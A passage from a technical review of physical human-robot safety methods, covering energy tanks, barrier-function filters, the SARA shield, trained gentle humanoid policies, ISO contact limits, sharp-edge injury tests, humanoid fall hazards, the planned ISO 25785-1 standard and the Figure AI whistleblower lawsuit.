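Developers can also penalise harmful contacts during training. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) reviews such methods for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Some produce very few violations, but none can rule them out. Thumm and Althoff instead put a filter around the learned controller and ran the two at different rates. The controller might choose a new target five times a second while the filter checks the arm's motion 250 times a second. Five decisions a second are enough to plan a route, but the filter has to check more often because a hand moving at 2 m/s covers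 40 cm between one decision and the next.

### Energy tanks

An energy tank is a software tally of how much energy the motors may still put into the arm's motion. The tally falls when the arm speeds up and rises when it brakes. In *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi designed a tank for the ISO limits.

Suppose the controller asks for a force F while the arm moves at speed v in the same direction. Over one control cycle of length τ, the motors would add an energy of τFv. The filter multiplies the force by a factor α:

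α = min(1, (T − ε)/(τFv))

Here T is the energy in the tank and ε is the minimum allowed. As long as the tank holds enough energy, α is 1 and the command passes unchanged. At the minimum, α is 0, so the motors can brake the arm but not speed it up. Scaling the force preserves its direction, which matters when the arm has to follow a particular line.

Energy that leaves the tank becomes kinetic energy of the arm, so the sum of the two stays constant. An arm that starts at rest can never have more kinetic energy than the tank's initial energy minus the floor. The filter can enforce this limit without a model of the arm's mass.

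Benzi and colleagues simulated a KUKA arm moving near a person's chest, for which they allowed 1.6 J of energy. They set this limit by filling the energy tank with 5.0 J and requiring at least 3.4 J to stay in it. When the shoulder became the nearest body part, they lowered the minimum to 2.5 J, which let the arm carry 2.5 J. In both parts of the motion, the arm at times exceeded the speed limits of 0.29 and 0.37 m/s they had calculated from the standard's formula.

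The comparison exaggerates the gain because those two speeds fit the clamping limits of 140 N for the chest and 210 N for the shoulder, while the energies of 1.6 and 2.5 J correspond to twice those forces. If the formula had also used the doubled forces, it would have given speed limits of about 0.58 and 0.74 m/s.

The simulation also switched only from a stricter limit to a looser one. If the nearest body part had changed from the shoulder to the chest, an arm carrying 2.5 J would have had to lose 0.9 J within a one-millisecond cycle. No motor can do that, so the filter would need to predict the change and brake in advance. Benzi and colleagues leave a formal proof of safety during switching to future work.

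The design has a more serious gap when the arm presses on someone. The software adds to the tank any energy that the surroundings take from the arm, so that a harmless bump does not drain it. But when the arm presses slowly on a trapped hand, the tissue absorbs energy, the software adds the same amount to the tank, and the motors can use it to press harder. The proof covers only kinetic energy, which stays close to zero throughout, so a separate safeguard has to keep the sustained force below 140 N.

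Zanella and colleagues warn that passivity alone does not make a robot safe. A robot is passive, roughly, if it cannot generate unlimited energy and therefore stays stable in contact with unknown surroundings. Engineers often use tanks to prove passivity, but a tank with an enormous budget satisfies the proof while letting almost every command through. Releasing a permitted amount of energy very suddenly can also be hazardous, so some newer designs limit power as well. One of these combines a tank with barrier functions but cannot set strict upper limits on energy and power at the same time, which makes it hard to check against the ISO limits.

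For free contact, however, the tank is stricter than necessary because it does not account for recoil. A budget of 0.52 J, corresponding to the hand's transient limit, would limit the 12 kg arm to 0.30 m/s, whereas the two-mass formula permits 1.35 m/s.

It is easier to limit how hard a robot presses if its energy budget includes the virtual spring through which a control loop pulls each joint towards its target. Saqib, Andrade Chavez and Charbonneau (2026), in *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, add the spring's energy to the arm's kinetic energy and soften the spring as the total nears a limit. Their hardware test used a spring stiffness of 5 Nm per radian and a limit of 0.15 J. At that stiffness, a joint holding the full 0.15 J would exert a torque of √(2 × 5 × 0.15), or about 1.2 Nm, which is a force of only 2.4 N half a metre from the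 joint.

In the test, someone pushed the shoulder of a TALOS humanoid. The arm's energy reached 0.17 J with an ordinary controller and stayed below the 0.15 J limit with the adaptive one. The adaptive controller made the arm softer, so it gave way by 0.47 radians instead of 0.185 and took 4.30 seconds to return instead of 1.52. The test was mild, since the ordinary controller exceeded the limit by only 0.02 J. Saqib and colleagues note that a strong enough push can break the limit and that the method needs an accurate model of the arm. They add that limiting energy does not prevent a sharp part from puncturing the skin.

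Tanks also work with learned controllers. Zanella and colleagues cite a reinforcement learning agent that learned to do its task within a set energy limit, and note that the tank can enforce this limit both during and after training.

### Control barrier functions

A tank allows full power until the budget runs out. A control barrier function makes the filter intervene gradually. The engineer defines a quantity h that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the boundary, and requires every command to satisfy

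dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. The margin h may shrink, but more and more slowly as it gets smaller. It never falls below h(0)·e^(−γt), so a robot that starts inside the boundary stays inside.

To limit the arm's kinetic energy K to a value E, for example, the engineer can set h = E − K. The rate at which the motors add kinetic energy is their power P, so the condition becomes

P ≤ γ(E − K)

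For a trapped hand, E is 0.13 J. If the arm carries 0.09 J and γ is 10 per second, the motors may add energy at no more than 0.4 W. At 0.13 J, they may add none. Among all commands that meet the condition, the filter picks the one with the smallest squared difference from the controller's command.

In 2020, Ferraguti and colleagues used a barrier function to enforce the standard's speed limits for contact. Benzi, Ferraguti and colleagues later described the function's safe set as very conservative because it is a collection of ellipses, and noted that the filter behaves abruptly when an ellipse switches on or off.

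*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to speed and separation monitoring. Its filter sets h to the smallest distance that would separate the person and the robot if the robot braked now, minus a required margin of 25 cm. A camera tracks 18 points on the person's body, and the filter recalculates the distances 500 times a second.

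Their comparison shows how much ordinary separation monitoring can reduce a robot's output. It assumes that the person approaches at 1.6 m/s and that the robot takes 0.15 seconds to react, then brakes at 2.5 m/s². With these values, the robot may move at about 0.57 m/s when the person is a metre away and must stand still when they are within 49 cm. In a 15,000-second simulation, a robot under this rule completed 41 laps of a pick-and-place task, while one with a simple barrier-function filter completed 994.

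That filter pushed the arm well off its path to avoid the person, which can confuse them or drive the arm into nearby equipment. A second version lets the arm slow down along its planned path and limits how far it can stray from it. This reduced the average path error by 63% in simulation and by about half on a real UR10e.

The gain depends on an optimistic prediction of the person's motion. The filter measures their speed and acceleration and predicts their motion as if the acceleration stays constant while the robot brakes, rather than as if they are always approaching at 1.6 m/s. Parma and colleagues expect the 25 cm margin to absorb any error. However, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s needs 0.35 seconds to react and stop, and a resting hand that suddenly darts towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 56 cm in that time.

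A barrier function also guarantees safety only while the motors can carry out some command that satisfies its condition. After a sensor delay or a sudden movement, there may be no such command, and the filter of Parma and colleagues then brakes as hard as it can. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) lists the lack of a feasible command among the ways active safety can fail, along with losing sight of the person, mispredicting their motion, using an inaccurate model and receiving measurements too late.

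### One control cycle of SARA shield

A reachability-based shield calculates a set that contains every position the person could reach within a given time, rather than predicting their most likely movement. It calculates a similar set for the robot. SARA shield, by Thumm and colleagues, is the most complete example for power and force limiting. It ran once every 6 milliseconds on their real robot.

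Suppose the gripper is crossing the bench at 0.8 m/s when the learned controller sends a new target. The shield plans an intended motion towards the target for the next cycle, followed by a fail-safe motion that brakes the arm to a standstill along the same path. It checks the two together and approves the intended motion only if the fail-safe motion can end it safely.

The shield next encloses each link of the arm and each part of the worker's body in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. The robot's capsules cover the whole planned motion, plus any error in how the motors follow it. The body's capsules start from the measured position and grow at 1.6 m/s, with an allowance for measurement error and delay. If the arm needs 0.2 seconds to stop, the worker's hand could be anywhere within 32 cm of its starting point. The arm travels about 8 cm while braking, so a hand half a metre away is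 out of reach and the shield allows the motion whatever its speed.

If the capsules overlap, contact is possible, and the shield checks whether the person could be clamped. A hand can be trapped against the bench only if it can reach the bench, the gap between the robot arm and the bench becomes smaller than the hand is thick, and some point on the robot arm is moving towards the bench. If any of these conditions fails, the shield rules out clamping against the bench. It makes similar checks for clamping between two links of the robot.

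Two hands on top of each other can fill a gap that is too wide for one. The shield therefore combines body parts that could touch each other into a single virtual part, adding their thicknesses and applying the lowest of their energy limits.

The last check compares the arm's kinetic energy with a limit for the body part, the type of contact and the shape of the robot's surface. For contact on a given link, the calculation counts only the joints between the base and that link, since a spinning wrist does not make the elbow hit harder. The limits for sharp shapes come from skin-injury experiments. For a tool with an edge, the limit is 0.02 J if the hand is clamped and 0.375 J if it is free. If the bench robot moves as a single mass of 12 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of 0.06 m/s and 0.25 m/s.

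If every part of the planned motion passes, the arm carries out the intended motion for one cycle. Otherwise, it follows the fail-safe motion that the shield approved in an earlier cycle.

### Why one safe cycle leads to the next

The proof is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe. Suppose that at the start of some cycle it has an approved fail-safe motion. During that cycle, the shield checks the next intended motion together with a new fail-safe motion. If both pass, the arm can proceed, with the new fail-safe motion as its approved way to stop. If either fails, the arm follows the old fail-safe motion until it stands still. In both cases the arm is safe in the next cycle, and the same argument applies to every later cycle.

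The old fail-safe motion remains valid even though the person has moved since the shield approved it, because the capsules already included every movement the person could have made. The proof does not depend on the learned controller, so even if the controller sent random targets, the arm would stop and start often but stay within the energy limits.

In the 2022 version, Thumm and Althoff required the arm to stand still before anyone could touch it. SARA shield requires only that the arm be slow enough by the time contact becomes possible, so the arm can keep working next to a person.

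The proof covers only the initial impact, though, and a stopped arm can still hold a trapped hand against the bench. Thumm and colleagues rely on a separate reaction to deal with the sustained force, which a force sensor on the gripper triggered in their tests.

### How SARA shield performed

In the simulations with recorded human motion, the robot covered 92.6% of the unfiltered path with SARA shield and 59.2% with the 2022 approach, which stops the robot before any contact. A method by Haddadin and colleagues, which calculates the arm's reflected mass but assumes that the person stands still, reached 83.4%. The six participants had done their tasks beside a stationary robot, so the recordings did not include reactions to a moving one. A test with a real moving robot gave similar results, with 93.7% for SARA shield and 55.9% for stopping before contact.

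SARA shield's figure fell to 82.3% without the distinction between clamped and free contact. This makes sense for sharp tools, because their limits differ so much between the two cases. But a blunt gripper also gained about ten percentage points from the distinction, which is harder to explain because the published table gives blunt surfaces the same energy limit in both cases.

To test clamped contact, Thumm and colleagues drove the robot into a force-measuring device, using four tool shapes and settings for five body regions. None of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. The energy limit for blunt contact with the hand is 0.49 J, which corresponds to about 270 N on trapped tissue. The shield therefore applies the standard's transient limit to clamped contact, which is the more lenient of the two defensible readings of the standard.

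For free contact, the team let the robot hit a pendulum and used the height of the pendulum's swing to calculate the energy it received. That energy always stayed below the limit, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method assumes that the two bodies bounce apart without losing energy, and the team found signs that some energy was lost at higher speeds. If a robot and a pendulum of equal mass moved on together after the impact, the pendulum would receive only a quarter of the robot's energy. The robot could then have had up to four times the energy limit and still passed.

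The team also entered the body part's position by hand in the clamping tests, so these tests support the energy calculation but not the tracking that the rest of the shield depends on.

### What the proof assumes

SARA shield needs to measure the position of the person's body with a known maximum error and delay. The experiments used a motion-capture system, which few factories have. Thumm and colleagues suggest laser scanners or depth cameras instead, and Parma and colleagues report that manufacturers have begun to offer certified tracking of people. If the tracker is a neural network, it is hard to establish how often it misses a hand. Without a certified tracker, the engineer would have to keep the fixed limit of 0.15 m/s.

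The proof also assumes that no body part approaches the robot faster than 1.6 m/s. The 2022 version assumed 2 m/s and cited the same ISO standard. For an arm that stops in 0.2 seconds, the higher figure would enlarge the region around each hand from 32 to 40 cm. A worker who grabs for a falling component may well exceed both speeds.

The energy check leaves out the person's own speed because Thumm and colleagues assume that nobody actively moves into a harmful contact. A worker who swings an arm into the robot can therefore be hit harder than the energy limit is meant to allow.

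The shield also requires a model of every fixed object that could trap someone. An engineer can provide one for a well-ordered cell, but it would not include a crate that somebody has just put down. The shield would then treat a hand between the arm and the crate as free to move. With an edged tool, this would raise the permitted energy from 0.02 to 0.375 J. Thumm and colleagues suggest laser scanning to keep the model complete. They also use body dimensions that cover 95% of people and expect someone to inform the system when a larger person works nearby.

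The motors have to follow the planned path within a known error, and the engineer has to know the highest speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of every joint. Engineers can measure these for a given arm. The mass and shape of the held object are harder to determine when a learned controller picks up varied objects. A heavy part increases the arm's kinetic energy at a given speed, and holding a screwdriver gives a blunt gripper a sharp point. The shield would need this information from a source more reliable than the controller, or engineers would have to set it for the heaviest and sharpest object on the bench.

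SARA shield also depends on the robot being able to stop safely. An arm bolted to a bench can do this, but a walking humanoid that stops mid-step may fall on someone. Thumm and colleagues name humanoids and mobile robots with arms as future work.

### Policies trained to be gentle

Much of the recent work on humanoids relies on training instead. In *GentleHumanoid*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for the Unitree G1 humanoid to hug people, shake hands and help someone stand up. During training, a simplified model calculates how a compliant upper body would move. Virtual springs pull its shoulders, elbows and hands towards the intended motion, while simulated contacts push and pull on them with up to 25 N. If a spring's force exceeds a threshold, the model scales it down to that threshold. Training rewards the policy for making the robot move like the model.

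During training, the threshold changes every five seconds, within a range of 5 to 15 N. The policy also receives the threshold as an input, so an operator can later request a gentler hug or firmer support. Lu and colleagues measured forces with gauges and a pad of 40 pressure sensors around the waist. They report consistently lower peak forces than with two comparison policies, and no loss of task success.

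They chose thresholds well below the ISO limits. Even if 15 N acted on only a quarter of a square centimetre, the pressure would be 60 N/cm², half the chest limit of 120 N/cm². That would still hurt some people, since a quarter of the Mainz volunteers felt pain at the abdomen at 53 N/cm² or less. In a hug, the force spreads over about 16 cm², which gives 3 to 9 kPa, or less than 1 N/cm². Measurements of children's hugs range from under 7 kPa for soft ones to about 18 kPa for strong ones.

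But the threshold applies to the springs in the training model, and nothing on the real robot enforces it. The policy sends target positions to the joints 50 times a second, and an ordinary control loop moves the joints to those positions. The version that runs on the robot receives no force measurements, so it has to infer contact from how the joints have moved. A hard impact can peak in the 20 milliseconds between two commands.

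A limit on the driving force would not cap the force of an impact anyway, because a moving arm also has momentum. If a light arm with an effective mass of 1 kg touches a person's chest at 0.5 m/s, the two-mass model predicts a peak force of 78 N. This is still well within the standard's limit for the chest, but it is five times the highest threshold of 15 N, which applies only to the driving force.

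The low forces are thus a learned tendency of the policy, which developers have to demonstrate statistically. By the 3/n rule, they need about 3,000 representative contacts without a violation to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one contact in a thousand exceeds a force limit, and as many again after retraining. Testers could learn more from each contact by recording how close it came to the limit. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* defines such a margin as the permitted force minus the actual force, so a negative value marks a violation.

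Force data are particularly scarce for vision-language-action policies, which, like the controller at the bench, turn camera images and a written instruction into motion. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) points out that common test suites for these policies, such as LIBERO, were not designed around calibrated contact forces or a human body that yields when touched. A policy can therefore score well on them however hard it would press on a patient's arm. The new benchmark simulates a soft body that responds passively to contact, and it scores whether a successful contact is also physically acceptable.

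### The methods compared

| Method | What it guarantees | Main assumptions | Sensing | Effect on speed or task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy tank (Benzi and colleagues) | Kinetic energy stays below a set limit | The limit does not tighten suddenly; something else limits sustained force | Arm speed and contact force; nearest body part if the limit varies | Blocks acceleration at the limit |
| Softening joints (Saqib and colleagues) | Motion and spring energy stay below a limit, except after strong pushes | Accurate model of the arm | Joint positions and speeds | Return after a push took 4.30 s instead of 1.52 s |
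| Barrier function for separation (Parma and colleagues) | A minimum distance from the person | The person's acceleration stays constant while the arm brakes; a safe command exists | Body tracking | 994 laps, against 41 under the ordinary rule |
| Stopping before contact (Thumm and Althoff) | The arm stands still before anyone can touch it | Hands move at up to 2 m/s; bounded measurement error | Body tracking | 59.2% of the unfiltered path |
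| SARA shield (Thumm and colleagues) | Impact energy stays below a limit for the body part and type of contact | Hands move at up to 1.6 m/s; known surroundings and tools; nobody moves into harmful contact | Body tracking | 92.6% of the unfiltered path |
| Gentle policy (Lu and colleagues) | Nothing; low forces are a learned tendency | Use resembles training | Joint positions and body rotation | No loss of task success |

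The speed figures come from different robots and tasks, so only the two for stopping before contact and SARA shield are directly comparable.

Developers can also combine training with a filter. A policy that moves gently near people will trigger the filter less often, and the filter covers the cases where training fails. It helps to have the filter in place during training, because a policy that has never experienced an intervention may respond badly to one, for instance by repeating the blocked command. Thumm and Althoff found that their agent learned better when trained with a filter than without one. In their simulation a collision ended the training run, so the filter gave the agent more practice by preventing collisions.

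## Harms that the limits do not bound

A safety filter can enforce only the limits an engineer sets, and the contact limits apply to a blunt surface touching a healthy adult. A robot could cut somebody with a sheet of metal or drop a casting on their foot without exceeding those limits. An engineer can prevent some of these harms by adding another physical limit, but can only make others unlikely.

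### Sharp edges

The pressure limits cover sharp objects in principle, but in practice they amount to a ban on sharp contact. A point with an area of one square millimetre reaches the strictest limit for the hand, 190 N/cm², at a force of only 1.9 N. No useful robot could stay below that force, and sensor films cannot measure such contacts reliably.

Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, argue that designers cannot completely rule out contact with such objects when robots drive screws or handle circuit boards. To find out how this contact could injure a trapped hand, they dropped weights of 0.5 to 8 kg onto pigs' dew claws, which resemble human fingers, and onto chicken drumsticks. The weights landed at 0.2 to 2 m/s, and each had an aluminium tip in one of three shapes: a 90° wedge, the corner of a tetrahedron (called an "edge"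 in the papers) or a sheet 1.5 mm thick. After each of the 351 impacts on pig claws and 117 on drumsticks, the team examined the specimen for damage to skin, muscle and bone.

The table shows the average force in the impacts that cut the skin, with the spread.

| Shape | Pig claw (N) | Chicken drumstick (N) |
|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 1,279 ± 772 | 93 ± 27 |
| Corner | 496 ± 391 | 78 ± 18 |
| Sheet | 860 ± 448 | 94 |

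For a trapped hand, the standard allows 140 N, or 280 N in the transient phase. The chicken averages are below both limits and the pig averages are above both, though the corner results vary so widely that some cuts in pig skin probably occurred below 280 N. Human skin is about 2.3 mm thick on the back of the hand, compared with 0.6 to 1.5 mm for chicken and 1 to 6 mm for pig. Slaughterhouses also heat pig skin, which toughens it. The force that cuts a human finger is therefore probably between the chicken and pig values.

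Thumm and colleagues cite these tests as showing that the ISO limits are too high to prevent skin damage in clamped contact with sharp objects. The drop-test paper does not compare its results with the ISO limits. Its figures support the conclusion for the force limits, at least if human skin is more like chicken skin than pig skin, but not for the pressure limits, which a sharp corner would exceed almost immediately.

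A free hand can recoil when struck, so Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, tied pig claws and feet to one pendulum and hit them with another. The first pendulum had an effective mass of 2.6 kg to represent a hand and forearm, or 6.4 kg to represent a whole arm. The second represented a robot of 3 to 9 kg moving at up to 2 m/s. Of 714 valid impacts, 333 cut the skin and another 19 damaged tendon or bone.

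Low speeds were much safer. At up to 0.5 m/s, the wedge and the sheet did not cut the skin, but with the heavier arm the corner still cut it in about 17% of impacts. Each combination of shape, masses and speed had an average of six impacts. Six impacts without a cut are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true cut rate as high as 39%. The pendulum was also imprecise at low speed, and impacts meant for 0.25 m/s averaged 0.34 m/s.

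### How much faster a free contact may be

Thumm and colleagues report that serious skin injuries in free contact occurred at 5 to 20 times the speed needed in clamped contact. The pendulum paper reports only that the masses and speeds that cause injury are more than double those in clamped contact. Thumm and colleagues took energy limits for the hand from the two sets of tests, and these limits imply a factor of about three to six. The table converts them into speeds for the 12 kg arm at the bench, which is somewhat heavier than anything tested.

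| Shape | Energy limit, clamped (J) | Energy limit, free (J) | Speed, clamped (m/s) | Speed, free (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedge | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| Corner | 0.02 | 0.375 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Sheet | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Blunt surface | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

With the clamping limit of 140 N, the standard's formula allows this arm to approach a trapped hand at 0.15 m/s. That is slightly too fast for the sheet and more than twice the acceptable speed for the corner. The gap is larger for a free hand, where the formula allows 1.35 m/s but the acceptable speed for the corner is only 0.25 m/s.

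The table also seems to allow a wedge to hit a free hand with four times the energy allowed for a blunt gripper, because the blunt limits come from pain thresholds and the sharp ones from visible damage to dead tissue. Tests on dead tissue can't measure pain, and Kirschner and colleagues could not tell whether the imprints they saw would have become bruises on a living hand. An engineer should therefore apply the stricter of the two limits, which would cap free contact with a wedge or a sheet at 0.49 J as well.

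Many accidental contacts are glancing. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (Kirschner, Huber and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,080 impacts in which the shapes struck a movable specimen at an angle and slid along it. At 45°, 11% of the impacts caused an abrasion, a cut or a tendon injury. At 70°, which is closer to a head-on blow, 19% did. Causing an injury took more than twice as much energy as in head-on impacts, so limits based on head-on impacts should also cover glancing ones.

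The thresholds from these tests are uncertain. The team reports a threshold of 0.78 J for the corner, but the weakest blow in the experiment carried about 0.72 J, and the lowest settings still caused a few cuts. The true threshold may be lower, and the team calls for tests at lower energies. They define each threshold as the fifth percentile of the energies that caused an injury, and warn that staying below it does not fully exclude injury. They add that human thresholds are unlikely to be higher than those of pigs.

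A robot can still move some sharp objects slowly enough that they don't cut skin in tests. In the 2024 drop-test paper, Kirschner and colleagues chose a robot posture with an effective mass below 2 kg and drove a screwdriver and then a circuit board into pig claws fixed to a wall. The screwdriver hit bone 16 times at 0.1 m/s and the board 13 times at 0.2 m/s. Both left imprints, but neither cut the skin. Sixteen hits without a cut are too few to rule out a cut rate of one in six.

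So adding an energy limit based on the object's shape could cover many sharp contacts. As with SARA shield, the engineer has to know what the robot is holding or assume the sharpest object within its reach. The limit would not cover a kitchen knife, because the tests used unsharpened aluminium with 90° edges and, according to the 2026 paper, its thresholds apply only to comparable contact surfaces. A knife has to be sheathed or kept out of the robot's reach.

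### Eyes, throats and people outside the samples

None of the standard's 29 measuring points is on the eye or the front of the throat. DGUV prohibits any contact with the eyes or larynx, so there is no permitted force for a filter to enforce there.

A designer can limit the arm's position instead. A safety function could keep the arm below the shoulders of a worker who stands upright, but a worker who bends down for a screw lowers their face to bench level. Safety glasses would help protect the eyes but not the throat. Otherwise the robot has to detect the head and stop before reaching it, even if it is allowed to touch the hands. With SARA shield, for example, an engineer could set the energy limit for the head to zero. Thumm and colleagues instead allow 0.11 J for the whole head, based on the standard's figure for the face, but a limit meant for a cheek doesn't show what an eye can withstand.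 With a limit of zero, the protection would depend on how often the tracking system misjudges where the head is.

The pain experiments also tested only healthy adults of working age. ISO excludes places open to the public, children or non-working adults, so the limits roughly match these data, but a manufacturer cannot simply apply them to the same arm in a kitchen or a care home.

Children differ from adults in height as well as sensitivity. A six-year-old is about 115 cm tall, so an arm that works safely below an adult's head could be level with a child's face. The clamping limit for the face is 65 N, compared with 110 N for the adult abdomen that the designer might have had in mind. Researchers are unlikely to measure young children's pain thresholds by pressing a probe against them until it hurts. Kirschner and colleagues cite a study that estimated children's injuries from car accidents,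 but they note that crash data mostly concern severe injuries to the head, chest and neck. A robot in the home is more likely to pinch a finger than to cause injuries like these.

Older people often have thinner skin and more brittle bones, and many take drugs that make them bruise or bleed easily. Some people may also not feel pain in time to avoid injury. Diabetes can damage the nerves in the hands and feet, so a person barely notices a pressure that is injuring the skin. The argument for using pain as a stand-in for injury fails for that person. He or she may well be of working age and employed at the bench.

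In principle, a lower force limit would protect all these groups, since some force is always too small to hurt them, but researchers do not yet have the data to set it. A lower limit may also conflict with the robot's job. A care robot that catches a frail person as they stumble has to apply a large force to someone who can tolerate very little.

### What the robot carries

Contact limits work because the energy that could hurt a person comes from the robot's motion, which safety functions can measure. But a load has energy of its own. ISO's industrial robot standard excludes the most obvious cases, including molten metal, acids and radiating materials, but ordinary loads can still do serious harm.

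The force limits would not help if the robot dropped a part on someone, because the robot would no longer be touching the part when it hit. Suppose the arm holds a 2 kg part 90 cm above the floor and the learned controller opens the gripper too early. The part lands with about 18 J, 36 times the energy that SARA shield allows for a blunt blow to the hand. It may land on a foot, which is not one of the standard's twelve body regions.

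Other physical limits would help protect people from dropped parts. The designer can restrict the weight of the parts and how high the arm lifts them, and the employer can provide safety shoes. A spring-closed gripper will keep its grip if the power fails, but it will also keep hold of a trapped finger, so the designer needs some other way to free the finger.

When a robot carries a hot drink, a safety stop can cause an accident. An arm that moves at 0.8 m/s and stops in 0.2 seconds decelerates at 4 m/s². If the deceleration is steady, the surface of the liquid tilts by about 22° (the angle whose tangent is 4/9.81). In a mug 8 cm wide, the liquid rises by 1.6 cm at the front, and sloshing can take it higher. A filter that stops the arm to protect a worker's hand could therefore spill hot coffee on that hand. Stopping from 0.15 m/s in the same time tilts the surface by only about 4°.

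A lid would prevent most of the spill, and serving the drink cooler would limit the burn however the arm moves. These are also physical limits, but they apply to the load rather than the robot, so someone has to enforce them for every load the robot might pick up.

### Knocking somebody over

A push that does not hurt can still make someone fall. If a 70 kg person stands still with their centre of mass 10 cm in front of their heels, a torque of 70 × 9.81 × 0.1, or about 69 Nm, will tip them backwards. A robot pushing on the chest, 1.3 m above the floor, produces that torque with 53 N, less than half the sustained 140 N that the standard allows there.

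Most people lean into a push that is within the contact limits, or take a step back. Someone on a ladder may be unable to do either, and an older person may react too slowly. If they fall, they can be injured by hitting the floor, and the contact limits do not cover that impact.

A lower limit on sustained force would cover much of this risk. The 50 N allowed for the lightest class of industrial robots is just below the figure in the example. Limiting how long the push lasts would also help, since 140 N for a tenth of a second gives a 70 kg person a speed of only 0.2 m/s. But no force limit can prevent people from stumbling when a robot startles them without touching them.

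### Why stopping is not safe for a balancing robot

Safety functions and filters such as SARA shield can fall back on stopping a fixed arm, but a humanoid has no equally simple safe state. It stays upright by constantly adjusting how its feet press on the floor, so its motors, sensors and computer have to keep working. Without power, its knees and hips give way unless brakes lock them. With its joints locked, it stays up only if its centre of mass is above its feet and nobody bumps into it. In the middle of a step, the centre of mass is often not above the foot on the ground.

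A humanoid's fall can be far more violent than any contact the standard permits. Suppose a humanoid is 1.7 m tall, weighs 60 kg and topples like a rigid rod. Its centre of mass drops by 0.85 m, which releases 60 × 9.81 × 0.85, or about 500 J. The top of the rod hits the floor at √(3gL), where L is the rod's length, or about 7 m/s. Thumm and colleagues use an energy limit of 1.6 J for blunt contact with the chest. A person standing in the way would absorb only part of the 500 J, but even 1% would be about three times that limit.

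One option is a category 2 stop, in which the robot stops its task but keeps its power on and continues to balance. The balance controller then becomes part of the safety function. In many humanoids this controller is a neural network, and nobody can calculate its failure rate as they would for relays and sensors. Designers usually keep the learned part outside the safety functions, but in this case they cannot.

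The robot could also kneel or sit down before it cuts the power. This works if a person has come too close or someone has pressed a stop button, because the robot still has a few seconds of controlled motion. If a hip motor fails or the power is suddenly lost, the robot does not have that time. The rod in the example reaches the floor in a little over a second from a lean of 5°.

Keeping contact gentle may conflict with keeping balance, even when the robot is working properly. A humanoid that trips may have to throw out an arm or leg to recover. If a filter slows the limb to keep it within a contact limit, the robot may fall on the person the filter was meant to protect.

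A wide wheeled base with a low centre of mass keeps a robot upright without power, and an overhead tether can catch a walking robot if it falls, but both sacrifice some of the benefits of legs. Another option is to keep people out of the area where the robot could fall. If people may move at 1.6 m/s, the speed used in SARA shield, someone could cover 2 m during the fall, so the clear zone would have to extend about 3.7 m from the robot. For a free-standing humanoid that works within arm's reach of people, the remaining protection is a low probability of falling.

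### The planned standard for balancing robots

Existing standards do not cover this hazard well. According to a BSI-published proposal for a new standard, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482, the service-robot standard, does not address industrial settings.

The new project is ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It avoids defining a humanoid. In ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026), Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, explains that the industry could not easily agree on what counts as one.

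ISO approved the work in May 2025. Franklin said more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part and aimed to publish around May 2028, which she called fast for a standard. By mid-2026 the document had reached the committee-draft stage, when national standards bodies comment on a first full text.

The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It does not cover robots whose movement a person controls remotely, or the dangerous loads that ISO 10218 also excludes. A separate second part is planned on integrating these robots into whole applications.

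Production is well ahead of this timetable. Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that China built more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and expected to build more than 100,000 over the whole year. If output just stays at that level, Chinese factories will have built well over 200,000 by May 2028, though some will go to places the standard does not cover.

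### The Figure AI lawsuit

Robert Gruendel, formerly head of product safety at the robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, in a case that concerns how hard a humanoid can hit. He claims that the company dismissed him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

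Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes the complaint, in which Gruendel alleges that in impact tests in July 2025 the robot moved at "super-human speed" and produced forces "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". By his calculation, this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator next to an employee and left a quarter-inch-deep gash in its steel door. The tests involved the Figure 02 model. Futurism reports that the company said this model had spent 11 months working at a BMW plant in the United States.

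A Figure AI spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were "falsehoods" it would discredit in court. The case appears to have had no ruling or settlement by early December 2026.

The figure of twenty times is hard to interpret without knowing which part of the body it refers to. At the nine points listed earlier from the Korean clamping experiment, pain began at forces between 31 N (jaw muscle) and 142 N (fingertip), so twenty times the threshold could be anything from about 600 to 2,800 N. Any force in that range would exceed the standard's limits for every body region. If the allegation is accurate, the robot had no effective contact limits, and limiting the speed and force of its arms would have addressed the danger.

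Two other allegations relate to harms that such limits would not prevent. Gruendel says that when he joined, the company had no formal incident-reporting system, and that it later had no way to track near misses. A company without these systems could not estimate how often its robots fail either. He also says the company supported, then largely abandoned, a project to add an emergency stop. A stop button that cut power might have prevented a second punch, but could also have made a standing robot fall.

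### Harm without contact

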